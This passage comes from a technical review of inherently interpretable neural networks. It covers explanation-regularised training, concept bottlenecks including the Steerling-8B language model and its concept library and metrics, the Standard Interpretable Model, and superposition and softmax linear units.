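Explanations improved on every dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. However, Plumb and colleagues chose the penalty weight that gave the lowest validation loss, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy the models would lose if their explanations were improved further.

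The researchers also tested ExpO on people. Participants recruited online saw a house and an explanation of its predicted price, and had to raise the prediction to a target by changing one feature at a time. The researchers kept the results of 54 participants, who needed an average of 8.00 changes with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the normal one. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 participants chose ExpO's, 11 chose the normal network's and 15 had no preference.

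This is one of the few cases where researchers optimised a measure and then checked that people still benefited. But the task closely suits the measure, because someone predicting the effect of a small change needs an explanation that is faithful for nearby inputs. Plumb and colleagues also hid the features' names so that participants could not use their own knowledge, so the study could not show whether ExpO helps a surveyor notice that a model values houses for the wrong reasons.

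### Using people's response times

Path length and fidelity are both proxies for human understanding. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) measured understanding directly by timing how long people took to work out a model's prediction for a given input. The faster people are, the higher the model scores. This score serves as a prior, a preference among models before considering the data, and the method looks for the model with the best combination of prior and fit to the data.

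Nobody can run a user study for every candidate model, so the method trains many varied models and keeps those above an accuracy threshold. This is the tolerance rule described earlier, with response time as K. The method then measures people's response times on a few of these models and predicts the rest with a Gaussian process, a statistical model based on how similar the candidates are. Each prediction has a margin of uncertainty.

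The method next tests the model with the lowest predicted time minus its uncertainty. Suppose the process predicts 12 seconds for one model, with an uncertainty of 1 second, and 14 seconds for another, with an uncertainty of 4. The method tests the second model, because 14 − 4 is less than 12 − 1. That model may turn out to be slower, but the result will improve the predictions for similar models.

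For neural networks, people see a small model that imitates the network around one input. They answer questions only about inputs near the boundary between two answers, because elsewhere the network gives the same answer to every nearby input and people would have nothing to work out.

In simulations, Lage and colleagues (2018) substituted one computed measure, such as path length or the number of features used, for human response time. The best model by one measure sometimes ranked very low by another. Evaluating the right measure on a few inputs worked better than computing the wrong one precisely, which supports running a small user study. Their user study with machine-learning researchers suggested that different measures suit different datasets, but the trends were not statistically significant.

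*Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019) also used human tests to choose among models, comparing 12. People's performance rose and then fell as one setting of the models increased, so a designer who assumed that higher was always better would have chosen badly. A version that set this value automatically also did well, without any human testing. However, the study used only two instances from the simulation.

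In both studies, people help choose among models that are already trained. The optimiser receives no gradients from their response times, so this feedback can't steer it towards a model that ordinary training would not find.

### Networks that compute their own explanations

Some researchers instead build the explanation into the calculation, so that the network's output is literally a sum of contributions:

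f(x) = α₁(x)·x₁ + α₂(x)·x₂ + … + constant

This looks like linear regression, except that a neural network computes new coefficients α for each input. A loan applicant would receive her own formula, and its terms would add up exactly to her score.

An explanation can add up exactly to a network's output and still mislead. Suppose a network computes x³ as x² × x, with x² as the coefficient. At x = 2 the coefficient is 4, which suggests that raising x by 0.1 would add about 0.4 to the output. It would add about 1.26, because the coefficient also changes. Ji and colleagues warn that without further constraints, such coefficients can encode spurious correlations or depend on complicated interactions between features. Self-explaining neural networks, a 2018 design, address this with a penalty that keeps the coefficients close to the network's input gradient. In the example, the penalty would apply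 to the gap between the coefficient of 4 and the true slope of 12.

Plumb and colleagues compared a self-explaining network with ExpO on a breast cancer dataset. The self-explaining network was easier to explain than an ExpO network tuned for accuracy, but made several times as many mistakes. When they strengthened ExpO's penalty until the two were about equally accurate, LIME explained the ExpO network better than the self-explaining one. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the self-explaining network supplies its own explanations. Those had about a hundredth of the error of LIME's explanations of the strongly penalised ExpO network, but were nearly ninety times less stable.

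*Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, 2024) drops the gradient penalty. A mesomorphic network outputs a linear model for each case, and that linear model makes the prediction. Training minimises the prediction loss plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which favours models with few large coefficients. On 35 classification datasets, the network's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a comparable black-box network or of CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program. It was significantly more accurate than single trees and logistic regression.

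The explanations are also very fast to compute. For a census dataset of about 49,000 people, the mesomorphic network took 0.02 seconds, while SHAP took 565 seconds to explain the comparable black box.

The explanations' quality depended on the data. Kadra and colleagues used three artificial datasets to measure how well the stated contributions matched each feature's actual effect, with 1 as a perfect score. The mesomorphic network scored 0.987 when the true relationship was linear. When it was curved, the network scored 0.621, while a version of SHAP scored 0.970. On another measure, infidelity, the network matched or beat every rival on all three datasets. Coefficients that change from case to case, as in the x³ example, could explain the low score on curved data, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

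B-cos networks apply a similar idea to images. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. A B-cos unit keeps its weight vector at length 1 and also multiplies the sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between inputs and weights. With the power set to 1, an input of length 1 at 60 degrees to the weights gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while an aligned input of the same length gives 1. Because poorly aligned inputs produce weak responses, training tends to align the weights with the patterns that matter for the task.

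For any one image the cosines are fixed numbers, so the layers multiply out to a single linear formula over the pixels. A picture of its coefficients can show, for example, the outline of the dog that led to the answer "dog". Ji and colleagues class this as an architectural constraint because it holds without any penalty. The formula gives each pixel's exact contribution to the sum, but the viewer still has to work out what the highlighted pixels have in common.

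### Whether a gain in accuracy shows better reasons

Researchers often support these methods by showing that accuracy improves on data where shortcuts fail. The main challenge to this evidence comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Such models can do well in training without using the picture. For example, if most bananas in the training data are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" to any question about a banana's colour.

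To prevent this, several methods reward the model for relying on image regions that people have marked as relevant. These methods improved accuracy on test sets whose mix of answers differed from the training set's. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!*, found similar gains when they trained models with irrelevant regions instead. They concluded that the extra loss term acted as a regulariser that kept the model from overfitting to language shortcuts, and did not make it rely on the relevant regions. Their own simple regulariser, which needed no human marks, rivalled the best methods in accuracy.

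Rewarding good reasons may still be possible, but the result shows that better accuracy is weak evidence of better reasons unless researchers also try bad explanations and find that those don't help. Some of the earlier experiments partly include this control. Ross and colleagues trained their two-rule network with several sets of marks. When they marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. Marking only the corners reduced accuracy when data was scarce. The content of the marks therefore mattered, at least in this artificial task.

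Plumb and colleagues also compared ExpO with standard penalties on the weights, which don't target explanations. On the communities data, these penalties lowered the prediction error from 0.49 to 0.46 or 0.47, much as ExpO did, so ExpO's gain in accuracy there may come from ordinary regularisation. But they left the explanation error at about 0.12, compared with 0.079 for ExpO, so the improvement in explanations did require ExpO's own penalty.

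Researchers can also directly test what a model bases its answers on. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) runs each question three times: with all the objects in the picture, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. A model passes if its answer stays the same with only the relevant objects and changes with only the irrelevant ones. A model that calls a bus red when given only the trees and sky fails, even if the bus is red. The test depends on human labels of relevance, and pictures with missing objects are unusual inputs, but it distinguishes relying on the relevant objects from answering correctly.

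### Prescribing the shape of an effect

A recent method lets an expert specify how a feature should affect the output, which the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues could not do. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu, 2026) applies it to problems such as predicting the strength of concrete. The partial dependence of strength on age at 28 days is the network's average prediction when every sample's age is set to 28 days and its other features are left unchanged. Repeating this calculation for other ages gives a curve.

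The expert supplies the general form of the curve, here a × ln(age) + b, and training estimates a and b. The loss is

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × (network's curve − expert's curve)²

with both terms averaged over the data. The title calls this a constraint, but it works as a penalty. The network's curve is an average of its outputs, so the optimiser can differentiate it directly. Training alternates between adjusting the network and refitting the expert's curve to it. Each point on the curve requires running the network on the whole dataset, or on a random sample of it, so the method is slower than normal training and best suited to small datasets.

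With 100 or fewer training samples, the penalty reduced errors in predicting concrete strength, and it helped most when data was scarcest. The benefit was much larger when Claes and colleagues trained networks on concrete up to 15 days old and tested them on older samples. Networks trained without the penalty failed to follow the logarithmic curve beyond 15 days. Networks penalized for departing from the curve at evenly spaced ages across the full range were almost as accurate as if they had been trained on concrete of all ages. Applying the penalty only at the ages in the training data did not achieve this.

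Claes and colleagues also ran a test similar to the irrelevant-region control, giving the network a wrong curve based on the square root of age. On concrete of familiar ages, the benefit disappeared, so the gain there had depended on the expert being right. On older concrete, the wrong curve worked nearly as well as the logarithm. Both curves rise quickly and then more slowly, and this rough shape was apparently enough to prevent large prediction errors. A falling curve would be a stricter test because it would show whether any smooth curve helps or only one that is roughly right.

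Even a correct partial dependence curve shows only an average. If longer curing strengthened half of the mixtures and weakened the other half by the same amount, the curve would be flat, and a network could match it perfectly even though age affected every prediction. Claes and colleagues suggest extending the method to curves for individual cases, which would expose such differences. Without that extension, an engineer can check that the network treats age sensibly on average, but not for a particular mixture.

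## The case for making predictions pass through concepts that people can name

A concept bottleneck explains a prediction through concepts that people have named in advance, rather than through pixels or other input features. Researchers first used the design in small classifiers, and by 2026 they had applied it to a language model with eight billion parameters.

### How a concept bottleneck works

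Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck in 2020. It splits a network into two stages. The first stage turns the input into concept scores, and the second predicts the label from those scores alone:

input x → concepts c → label y

Suppose a network grades arthritis from knee X-rays. Its first stage scores "narrowed joint space" at 0.2 and "bone spurs" at 0.9. Its second stage computes severity as 3 × narrowing + 1 × spurs, which gives 1.5. A doctor who sees that the joint space is clearly narrowed changes 0.2 to 1, and the severity rises to 3.9. She has corrected the prediction without retraining the network or knowing how the first stage reads X-rays.

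Training needs true concept labels as well as the final label for each example. One loss measures how far the concept scores are from the true concepts, and another measures how far the prediction is from the true label. Practitioners can use the two losses in three orders:

- Independent: train the second stage on the true concepts, separately from the first stage.
- Sequential: train the first stage, then train the second stage on the scores it produces.
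- Joint: train both stages at once on a weighted sum of the two losses.

Independent training suits correction by a human, because the second stage was trained on true values and corrected scores resemble them. In ordinary use, however, the second stage receives imperfect scores such as 0.2, which were not in its training data. Sequential training removes that mismatch. Joint training places the fewest constraints on optimising label prediction, so it can change what the concept scores mean.

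Prototype networks, such as the 2019 image classifier ProtoPNet, use learned examples, called prototypes, instead of named concepts. Rudin suggests this approach for images. Training doesn't require a prototype to match a human concept, but Barbiero and colleagues note that people can decide what it means after training.

### Concept leakage and its remedies

A concept score can contain more information than its name suggests. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a variable named "sports" that also carries information about gender. Scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so a network could use 0.91 for men's matches and 0.94 for women's. A reader would take both to mean "sports", while the second stage could treat them differently. Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem, called concept leakage, in 2021. The calculated contribution of "sports"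 to the prediction would still be correct, but the name would not fully describe the information behind it.

Leakage happens because it improves predictions. As Gao and colleagues point out, a strict bottleneck often loses accuracy because it discards useful information that the concept list omits. If the scores can carry some of that information, an optimiser tends to encode it there.

One remedy is to feed the second stage true concept labels during training, as in independent training. The loss on the final prediction then can't change the concept scores, because it is calculated without them.

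Another option is to add a separate, unlabelled channel for information that the named concepts miss. The network may then send nearly everything through this channel and bypass the concepts. Developers therefore often penalise statistical dependence between the channel and the named concepts, to stop the channel from duplicating them. CB-LLM, a language model with a concept bottleneck, uses adversarial training for the same purpose. Gao and colleagues class such hybrids as intrinsic methods that trade some structural fidelity, the direct match between the explanation and the computation, for capability.

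All of these designs need concept labels, which are expensive to collect by hand, so developers often get them from another model. Barbiero and colleagues tested how reliable this is by coloring copies of a handwritten digit in deeper and deeper red and asking three models that handle both images and text which of two copies was redder. The models' answers differed in most cases and were often wrong. Two of the models, Moondream2 and Qwen2, could give a different answer when the images swapped places.

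The researchers then used Moondream2's internal representation to match each test image to the nearest of a set of reference images sorted by redness. This recovered the exact order, so the representation contained the information and the model failed only in turning it into an answer. The method needs references in a known order, which are easy to get for redness but much harder for sarcasm.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

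In August 2026 the company Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, the largest test of the idea so far. Steerling is a diffusion language model that learns by filling in hidden tokens (words or word fragments) and generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. A concept module sits between the main network and the layer that chooses tokens.

No suitable concept library existed, so Guide Labs built one from 6.6 million documents:

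1. A program cut the documents into 44 million short passages, and the language model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B tagged each one. This produced about 14 million distinct tags.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. Mistral rated how coherent each group was, and about 17,000 failed.
3. Mistral named the remaining groups, and repeated merging of near-duplicates left just over 33,000 concepts.
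4. A smaller model learned to assign the concepts to new text, and labelled 11 billion passages with them.

The final list has 33,732 entries, including about 80 for tone and 38 for references to demographic groups. The labelling model has about 0.6 billion parameters and processed 1.5 trillion tokens. Assuming the usual two operations per parameter per token, labelling took roughly 2% of the computation used to train Steerling.

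The labels are rough. On a scale where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present", Mistral rated the labelling model's choices 2.94 on average on new passages. Mistral was grading labels derived from its own tags, but people who rated small samples of the earlier tags and concepts scored them about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did, which is somewhat reassuring.

Guide Labs also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each concept, they listed the words with the highest lift, which is how often a word occurs in passages labelled with the concept divided by how often it occurs overall. Nine annotators saw the lists for 100 concepts without any names. In 55% of responses, the annotator judged that the list reflected a recognisable concept, while 27% rated the list borderline and 17% rated it incoherent or noisy. Eight annotators then rated candidate names for 34 of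 the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| The library, named by Mistral | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library's subject hierarchy | 2.08 |

Mistral therefore names word lists at least as well as people do. But the annotators judged the names against words from the labelled text, and the study used no data from inside Steerling. It supports the library but doesn't show whether the model's variable for a concept matches the concept's name.

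### Splitting each prediction into three parts

For every token, the main network produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. The concept module writes it as a sum:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Each known concept has its own vector of 4,096 numbers, which the module multiplies by the concept's score. The 101,196 unknown concepts work the same way, but they have no labels, and the model learns them during training. The residual is what remains of h after subtracting the sums of the known and unknown concepts' weighted vectors.

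Because the last layer is linear, a candidate token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, is also the sum of contributions from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual. If "goal" has a logit of 6.0, the known concepts might contribute 2.5, the unknown ones 3.0 and the residual 0.5. The 2.5 can be divided further into contributions from single concepts, such as football. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active for each token.

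The split is exact, as Guide Labs emphasises, but this follows from how the residual is defined. Replacing all the concept vectors with random ones would change the residual to compensate, and the three parts would still add up to 6.0. Likewise, raising a concept's score and recalculating the residual would leave the output unchanged, because the residual would fall by the same amount. An edit changes the output only if the residual stays fixed.

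To make the concepts matter, Guide Labs randomly dropped out part of the residual during training, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% later, so that the model could not rely on it completely. It kept the residual after testing a model with about 1.5 billion parameters without it. Every prediction in that test had to pass through known or unknown concepts, and the model became clearly worse. On HellaSwag, a four-choice test of common sense, its accuracy levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's margin over chance.

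### The four-term loss

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets out a training loss with four terms, to which Guide Labs gave equal weight:

L = L_language + L_concept + L_reconstruction + L_independence

The language term measures how well the model fills in hidden tokens. The concept term compares its concept scores with the passage labels. The reconstruction term trains the unknown concepts to match what is left of the hidden state after subtracting the correctly labelled known concepts, which shrinks the residual. The independence term penalises linear dependence between the known and unknown parts.

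The concept term has to deal with a mismatch, because the labels apply to whole passages while the model scores each token. If k is a concept's score at one token, the model treats the probability that the concept occurs somewhere in the passage as

1 − ∏(1 − k)

where the product runs over the hidden tokens in the passage. With two tokens scored 0.1 and 0.5, the probability is 1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55. One confident token is enough to satisfy a label, but so are many faint ones. A hundred tokens scored at only 0.01 give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63, although none of them is clearly about the concept.

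To limit leakage, Guide Labs first replaced the model's predicted concepts with the true labels every time, then reduced this to half the time. In a smaller model, reducing it to zero during pretraining did not harm performance on language tasks but damaged the concepts. A judge model rated how well each concept's most favoured tokens fitted its name, and the average was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when true labels were still used half the time. This is good evidence that true labels help concepts keep their meaning.

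Steerling can't depend on true labels in use, however, because nobody labels a user's text in advance. Guide Labs phased the labels out entirely during mid-training, a later stage of 150 billion tokens. From then on, the language term could again push extra information into the known scores, with only the concept term to keep those scores matched to their named concepts. The independence term does not prevent this, because it compares the known part with the unknown part and does not measure the information carried by a single named concept.

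### Whether the cost is small and fixed

Guide Labs claims that the concept module imposes a small penalty that stays constant as models scale up. They tested this on four families of smaller models: autoregressive models, which predict tokens from left to right, and diffusion models like Steerling, each with and without the module. They trained models of several sizes at each of four computing budgets, found the best size for each budget, and fitted curves through the results.

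| Family | Exponent for best model size | Exponent for loss | Estimated loss floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.528 | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 0.621 | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.632 | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.686 | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

An exponent of −0.060 means that ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.060, which lowers it by about 13%. An exponent of −0.070 lowers it by about 15%. The "fixed offset" is the difference between such exponents, so the gap between the two losses changes as compute increases. Taken literally, the exponents imply that the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

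Guide Labs does not believe this either. It attributes the steeper curves to the smallest concept models, which do unusually badly because the concept module takes up most of their parameters. The library is the same size in every model, so the module makes up roughly 89% of all parameters when the main network has about 10 million, compared with 4% in Steerling. The poor results at the small end make the improvement with scale look faster than it is. This explanation is sensible, but it also means the exponents can't show whether the true performance penalty is constant, shrinking or slowly growing.

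The data are also limited. The study's stated range of compute is three orders of magnitude, but the budgets for the small models run from 6 × 10^18 to 3.09 × 10^20 operations, a factor of about 50. The intervals around the loss floors are wide, and for diffusion models with concepts the interval runs from near zero to 2.47.

The module's share of parameters also won't necessarily keep falling, because Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. Steerling uses two vectors of 4,096 numbers for each known concept, one to detect it and one to represent it, so a million known concepts would add about 8.2 billion parameters and roughly double the model's size. Compressing these vectors, as Guide Labs already does for the unknown concepts, would reduce the increase.

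Guide Labs also extrapolated a curve from the small models to predict the loss of Steerling, which took about 250 times as much compute as the largest training runs in the study. The curve predicted a loss of 2.61 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), and the actual loss was 2.72. This means that Steerling gave the correct tokens about 10% less probability, on average, than predicted. A simpler curve missed by 0.47 nats. The result shows that the loss of a concept model is fairly predictable, which would help anyone planning a larger one, but that loss can still be much higher than it would be if predictions didn't have to pass through concepts.

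### How Steerling compares with other models

Pretraining took about 21 days on 320 A100 chips. Guide Labs compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute.

| Model | Average over seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
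| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The six models average 57.8%, so Steerling is 6 points, or about 11%, below them. That is respectable for its training budget. But the six fall into two groups, and Steerling belongs with the weaker two, about 8 to 16 points behind the other four. The gap grew after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling averaged 33.6% and five other tuned models averaged 45.4%.

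These comparisons can't isolate the concept module's effect on performance, because the other models differ from Steerling in training data and compute, and all but LLaDA are autoregressive. Some of Steerling's weaknesses clearly had other causes. Guide Labs traced a fall in its general-knowledge scores to hiding too many tokens late in pretraining, and its poor results in mathematics and code to having too little of such text in the training data. A direct test would need a second 8B diffusion model trained on the same data without the module, but Guide Labs built such pairs only at smaller sizes.

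### What the interpretability metrics count

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also claims, more surprisingly, that models with the concept module become easier to understand as they grow. This claim is based on four metrics, all of which improved with compute in the small models. Steerling's scores changed as follows.

| Metric | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
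|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Alignment of names and tokens (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Two of these are terms of the training loss, and the reconstruction term directly encourages a third, concept contribution. It is unsurprising that larger models trained for longer improved on them.

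Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is also a poor measure of how well the model detects the concepts present in a passage. The loss is an average over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If passages have about eight labels each, roughly what the labelling model assigned in tests, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would score about 0.0022, which is hardly worse.

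Concept contribution is the share of a logit that comes from concepts, after ignoring plus and minus signs:

(|known| + |unknown|) ÷ (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

The headline figure counts unlabelled concepts as well as named ones, so it doesn't measure how much of the prediction comes from concepts a user can read, which is what a user would most want to know. If known concepts contribute 0.5 to a logit, unknown ones 3.0 and the residual 0.5, the score is 3.5 ÷ 4, or 0.875. That is almost exactly Steerling's score after mid-training, yet only an eighth of the logit in this example comes from named concepts. Steerling's real share could be much higher or lower.

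Alignment is the best of the four metrics because no term in the pretraining loss ties a concept to particular words. It is a language model's rating of how well the tokens each concept favours match the concept's name. However, that language model was again Mistral, and mid-training included a term that rewarded words associated with each concept, so even this metric was close to a training target by the end.

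### Steering the model through its concepts

If a concept's vector represents the concept, adding that vector to the model's hidden state should make the model write about the concept. Guide Labs tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts and used Mistral to give each continuation two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for how well the text read. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low.

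| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but made the text less fluent. At first, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Guide Labs concluded that the model had not encountered injected concepts in training and so had no way to respond to them. During mid-training, it added four short phases on text with token-by-token labels, which rewarded the model for activating an injected concept and for using words associated with it. This improved the combined score, but only to the level that simple prompting had achieved earlier.

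The bottleneck alone did not make the model steerable, so steering needed its own training objective. Suppressing concepts also required an adjustment. Subtracting the vector for academic publishing made publishing words less likely, but it also promoted unrelated tokens whose vectors pointed the opposite way, such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Guide Labs now subtracts only the part of the vector that favours concept-related tokens.

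Unlike prompting, steering lets a user weaken or strengthen a concept and know which vector caused the change. For someone who only wants text on a topic, prompting works about as well.

### The Standard Interpretable Model

Guide Labs started from a design and looked for ways to measure it. In the Standard Interpretable Model, a theory published in June 2026, Barbiero and colleagues instead begin with a user and try to derive the design. Their user has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, can judge how strongly each one applies, and has limited time to reason. A model is interpretable for this user if it meets three premises:

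- Concept alignment: the model and the user agree on what each concept means. If the user judges one apple to be rounder than another, the model must score it as rounder.
- Concept–prediction dependency: the output depends only on the shared concepts. Changing the background of a photograph without changing any concept must not change the prediction.
- Hypothesis space alignment: the model combines concepts in a way the user can follow, such as a weighted sum. A rule with a thousand conditions would fail.

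A program can calculate a quantity for each premise. For the dependency premise, it compares the directions in which the output and the concepts change. Suppose a model has inputs a and b, its only concept equals a, and its output is a + b. Half of the output's squared gradient lies outside the concept's direction, so the violation is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A developer can then add the three quantities to the loss as penalties, or build them into the architecture as constraints. Penalties work with any network, but in Barbiero and colleagues' controlled experiments they made the premises hold only approximately, and only for inputs like the training data. A suitable architecture makes the premises hold for every input. For example, a second stage that receives only concept scores can't respond to the background of a photograph.

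Concept alignment is difficult to ensure. Barbiero and colleagues compared about fifty methods and found none whose architecture guarantees it. Existing methods assume alignment, encourage it with a loss or repair it afterwards. Even a perfect bottleneck can therefore use concepts that don't mean what the user thinks.

Barbiero and colleagues also applied the dependency measure to Steerling's known concepts. The violation fell below 0.1 once they included the 500 or so most active concepts, about 1.5% of the total. They conclude that Steerling's predictions depend almost entirely on those concepts. The violation stayed above 0.8 for the written reasoning of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model.

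This is encouraging but probably too strong. The measure checks whether directions overlap, and 500 concept detectors applied to the same hidden state may cover nearly every direction it can move in, whatever the concepts mean. When the researchers switched off all but 16 concepts, the dependency became exact but the predictions got worse. They do not recommend using the model that way.

### Whether the accuracy trade-off is an artefact of design

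Barbiero and colleagues' boldest conclusion is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models. Their argument starts by conceding the opposite. Concepts are computed from the input, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the input does. Restricting how the model combines them can only lose more. In symbols,

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

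where I measures shared information, Y is the answer, Ŷ the concept-based prediction, C the concepts and Z the input. A strict bottleneck therefore loses accuracy whenever the concepts leave out something useful.

One solution is to add a residual that recovers the information the concepts miss, under two conditions. The first is isolation, which means the residual must not affect how the concept-based part learns. The developer trains the concept-based part on its own loss, then trains the residual to correct its errors, and blocks the residual's gradients from reaching the concept-based part. Without isolation, a model that could recognise apples by texture might never learn to use roundness. The second condition is consistency, which means changing a concept must have the same effect with or without the residual. If setting "round" to 0 lowers the concept-based logit from 2.0 to 1.5, it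 must also lower a combined logit of 3.5 to 3.0.

To test this, the researchers trained small language models on simple children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A strict concept bottleneck had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and the version designed for isolation and consistency did best of the interpretable models. According to the paper's abstract, such models match ordinary ones, which somewhat overstates the results.

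The residual also affected how much control the concepts gave. With an unconstrained residual, changing a concept had only about a third of its effect in the strict bottleneck. In the isolated and consistent version, the effect was about twice that in the unconstrained one, and it was the same with the residual on or off. A small imitation of Steerling showed the weakest average effect, though suppressing a group of its concepts almost eliminated the related words. Barbiero and colleagues had to steer that model by injecting vectors into earlier layers, so its figures aren't fully comparable with the others.

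These are improvements over an uncontrolled side channel, but they don't remove the trade-off. With its residual switched off, the best interpretable model had a perplexity similar to that of the strict bottleneck, so most of its fluency came from the unreadable residual. The complete model also violates the dependency premise, since the residual can respond to a photograph's background while every concept stays the same. Only the concept-based part satisfies the premise, and the information limit still applies to that part. The argument establishes that one model can contain both an interpretable predictor and an accurate one.

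A better concept list would help where the concepts nearly determine the answer, as they might for a diagnosis. Language is harder because knowing that a story is cheerful and about dogs does not settle whether the next word is "the" or "a". Nearly all of Steerling's named concepts describe subject matter, so its unknown concepts and residual probably carry much of the grammar. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants to know why a model brought up a particular topic.

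A concept model with a residual bases each person's prediction on a mixture of named concepts and an unnamed remainder, whereas the hybrid models described earlier use either readable rules or a black box for each person. If named concepts contribute 0.4 of a diagnosis's logit of 3.0 and the residual contributes 2.6, a doctor can see that the concepts explain very little of the diagnosis and look for other evidence. She can do this only if the system shows her the size of the residual along with the concepts.

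## The case for making a network's internal connections sparse

A concept bottleneck shows which concepts contributed to a prediction, but the network that computes the concept scores is as opaque as any other. Advocates of sparse networks want people to be able to follow that computation through individual neurons and weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes training a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, instead of training an ordinary network and then trying to untangle it. The main obstacle to following a network's computation is superposition, which ordinary training seems to encourage.

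### Superposition

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons, but the network would benefit from tracking three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is about cooking and whether it is about tennis. The layer can represent each feature with a different combination of values across the two neurons.

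| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tennis | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the two neurons' values by that feature's row, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. A French text gives a total of 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two features, so French reads correctly as 1 and the others as 0. A French text about cooking gives the neurons the values 0.5 and 0.87, and both features then read as 0.5, half their proper strength. If such combinations are rare, this interference does little harm, and the network can represent three features with two neurons.

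Superposition makes it harder to understand a network by studying its neurons one at a time. Neuron 1 rises for French and falls for both cooking and tennis, so it has no single meaning. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an image-model neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. They thought it would be easier to avoid superposition during training than to undo it afterwards, as sparse autoencoders try to do. But if superposition arises because it lowers the loss, preventing it should make networks less accurate.

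### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, changed one operation in the transformer, the design behind most language models. Normally, each neuron's output depends only on its own input. They made the neurons in a layer compete, by multiplying each value by its softmax share:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. Multiplying each neuron's value by its share turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so strong neurons suppress weak ones. A feature held by one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

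On its own, this change made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, as the superposition hypothesis would predict. Adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's values to a standard spread, fixed this. Models of up to about 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

To measure interpretability, three of the researchers read the text that most activated each neuron and spent a minute or two deciding whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest cases. They rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons they could interpret rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model (64 layers), it rose from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60.

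The LayerNorm may also have allowed superposition to return. It rescales a vector that SoLU has shrunk, so a feature spread over many neurons can regain its strength. The rescaling also cancels softmax's division by a total, so that division doesn't affect the model's outputs. It changes only the values before the LayerNorm, which the raters saw.

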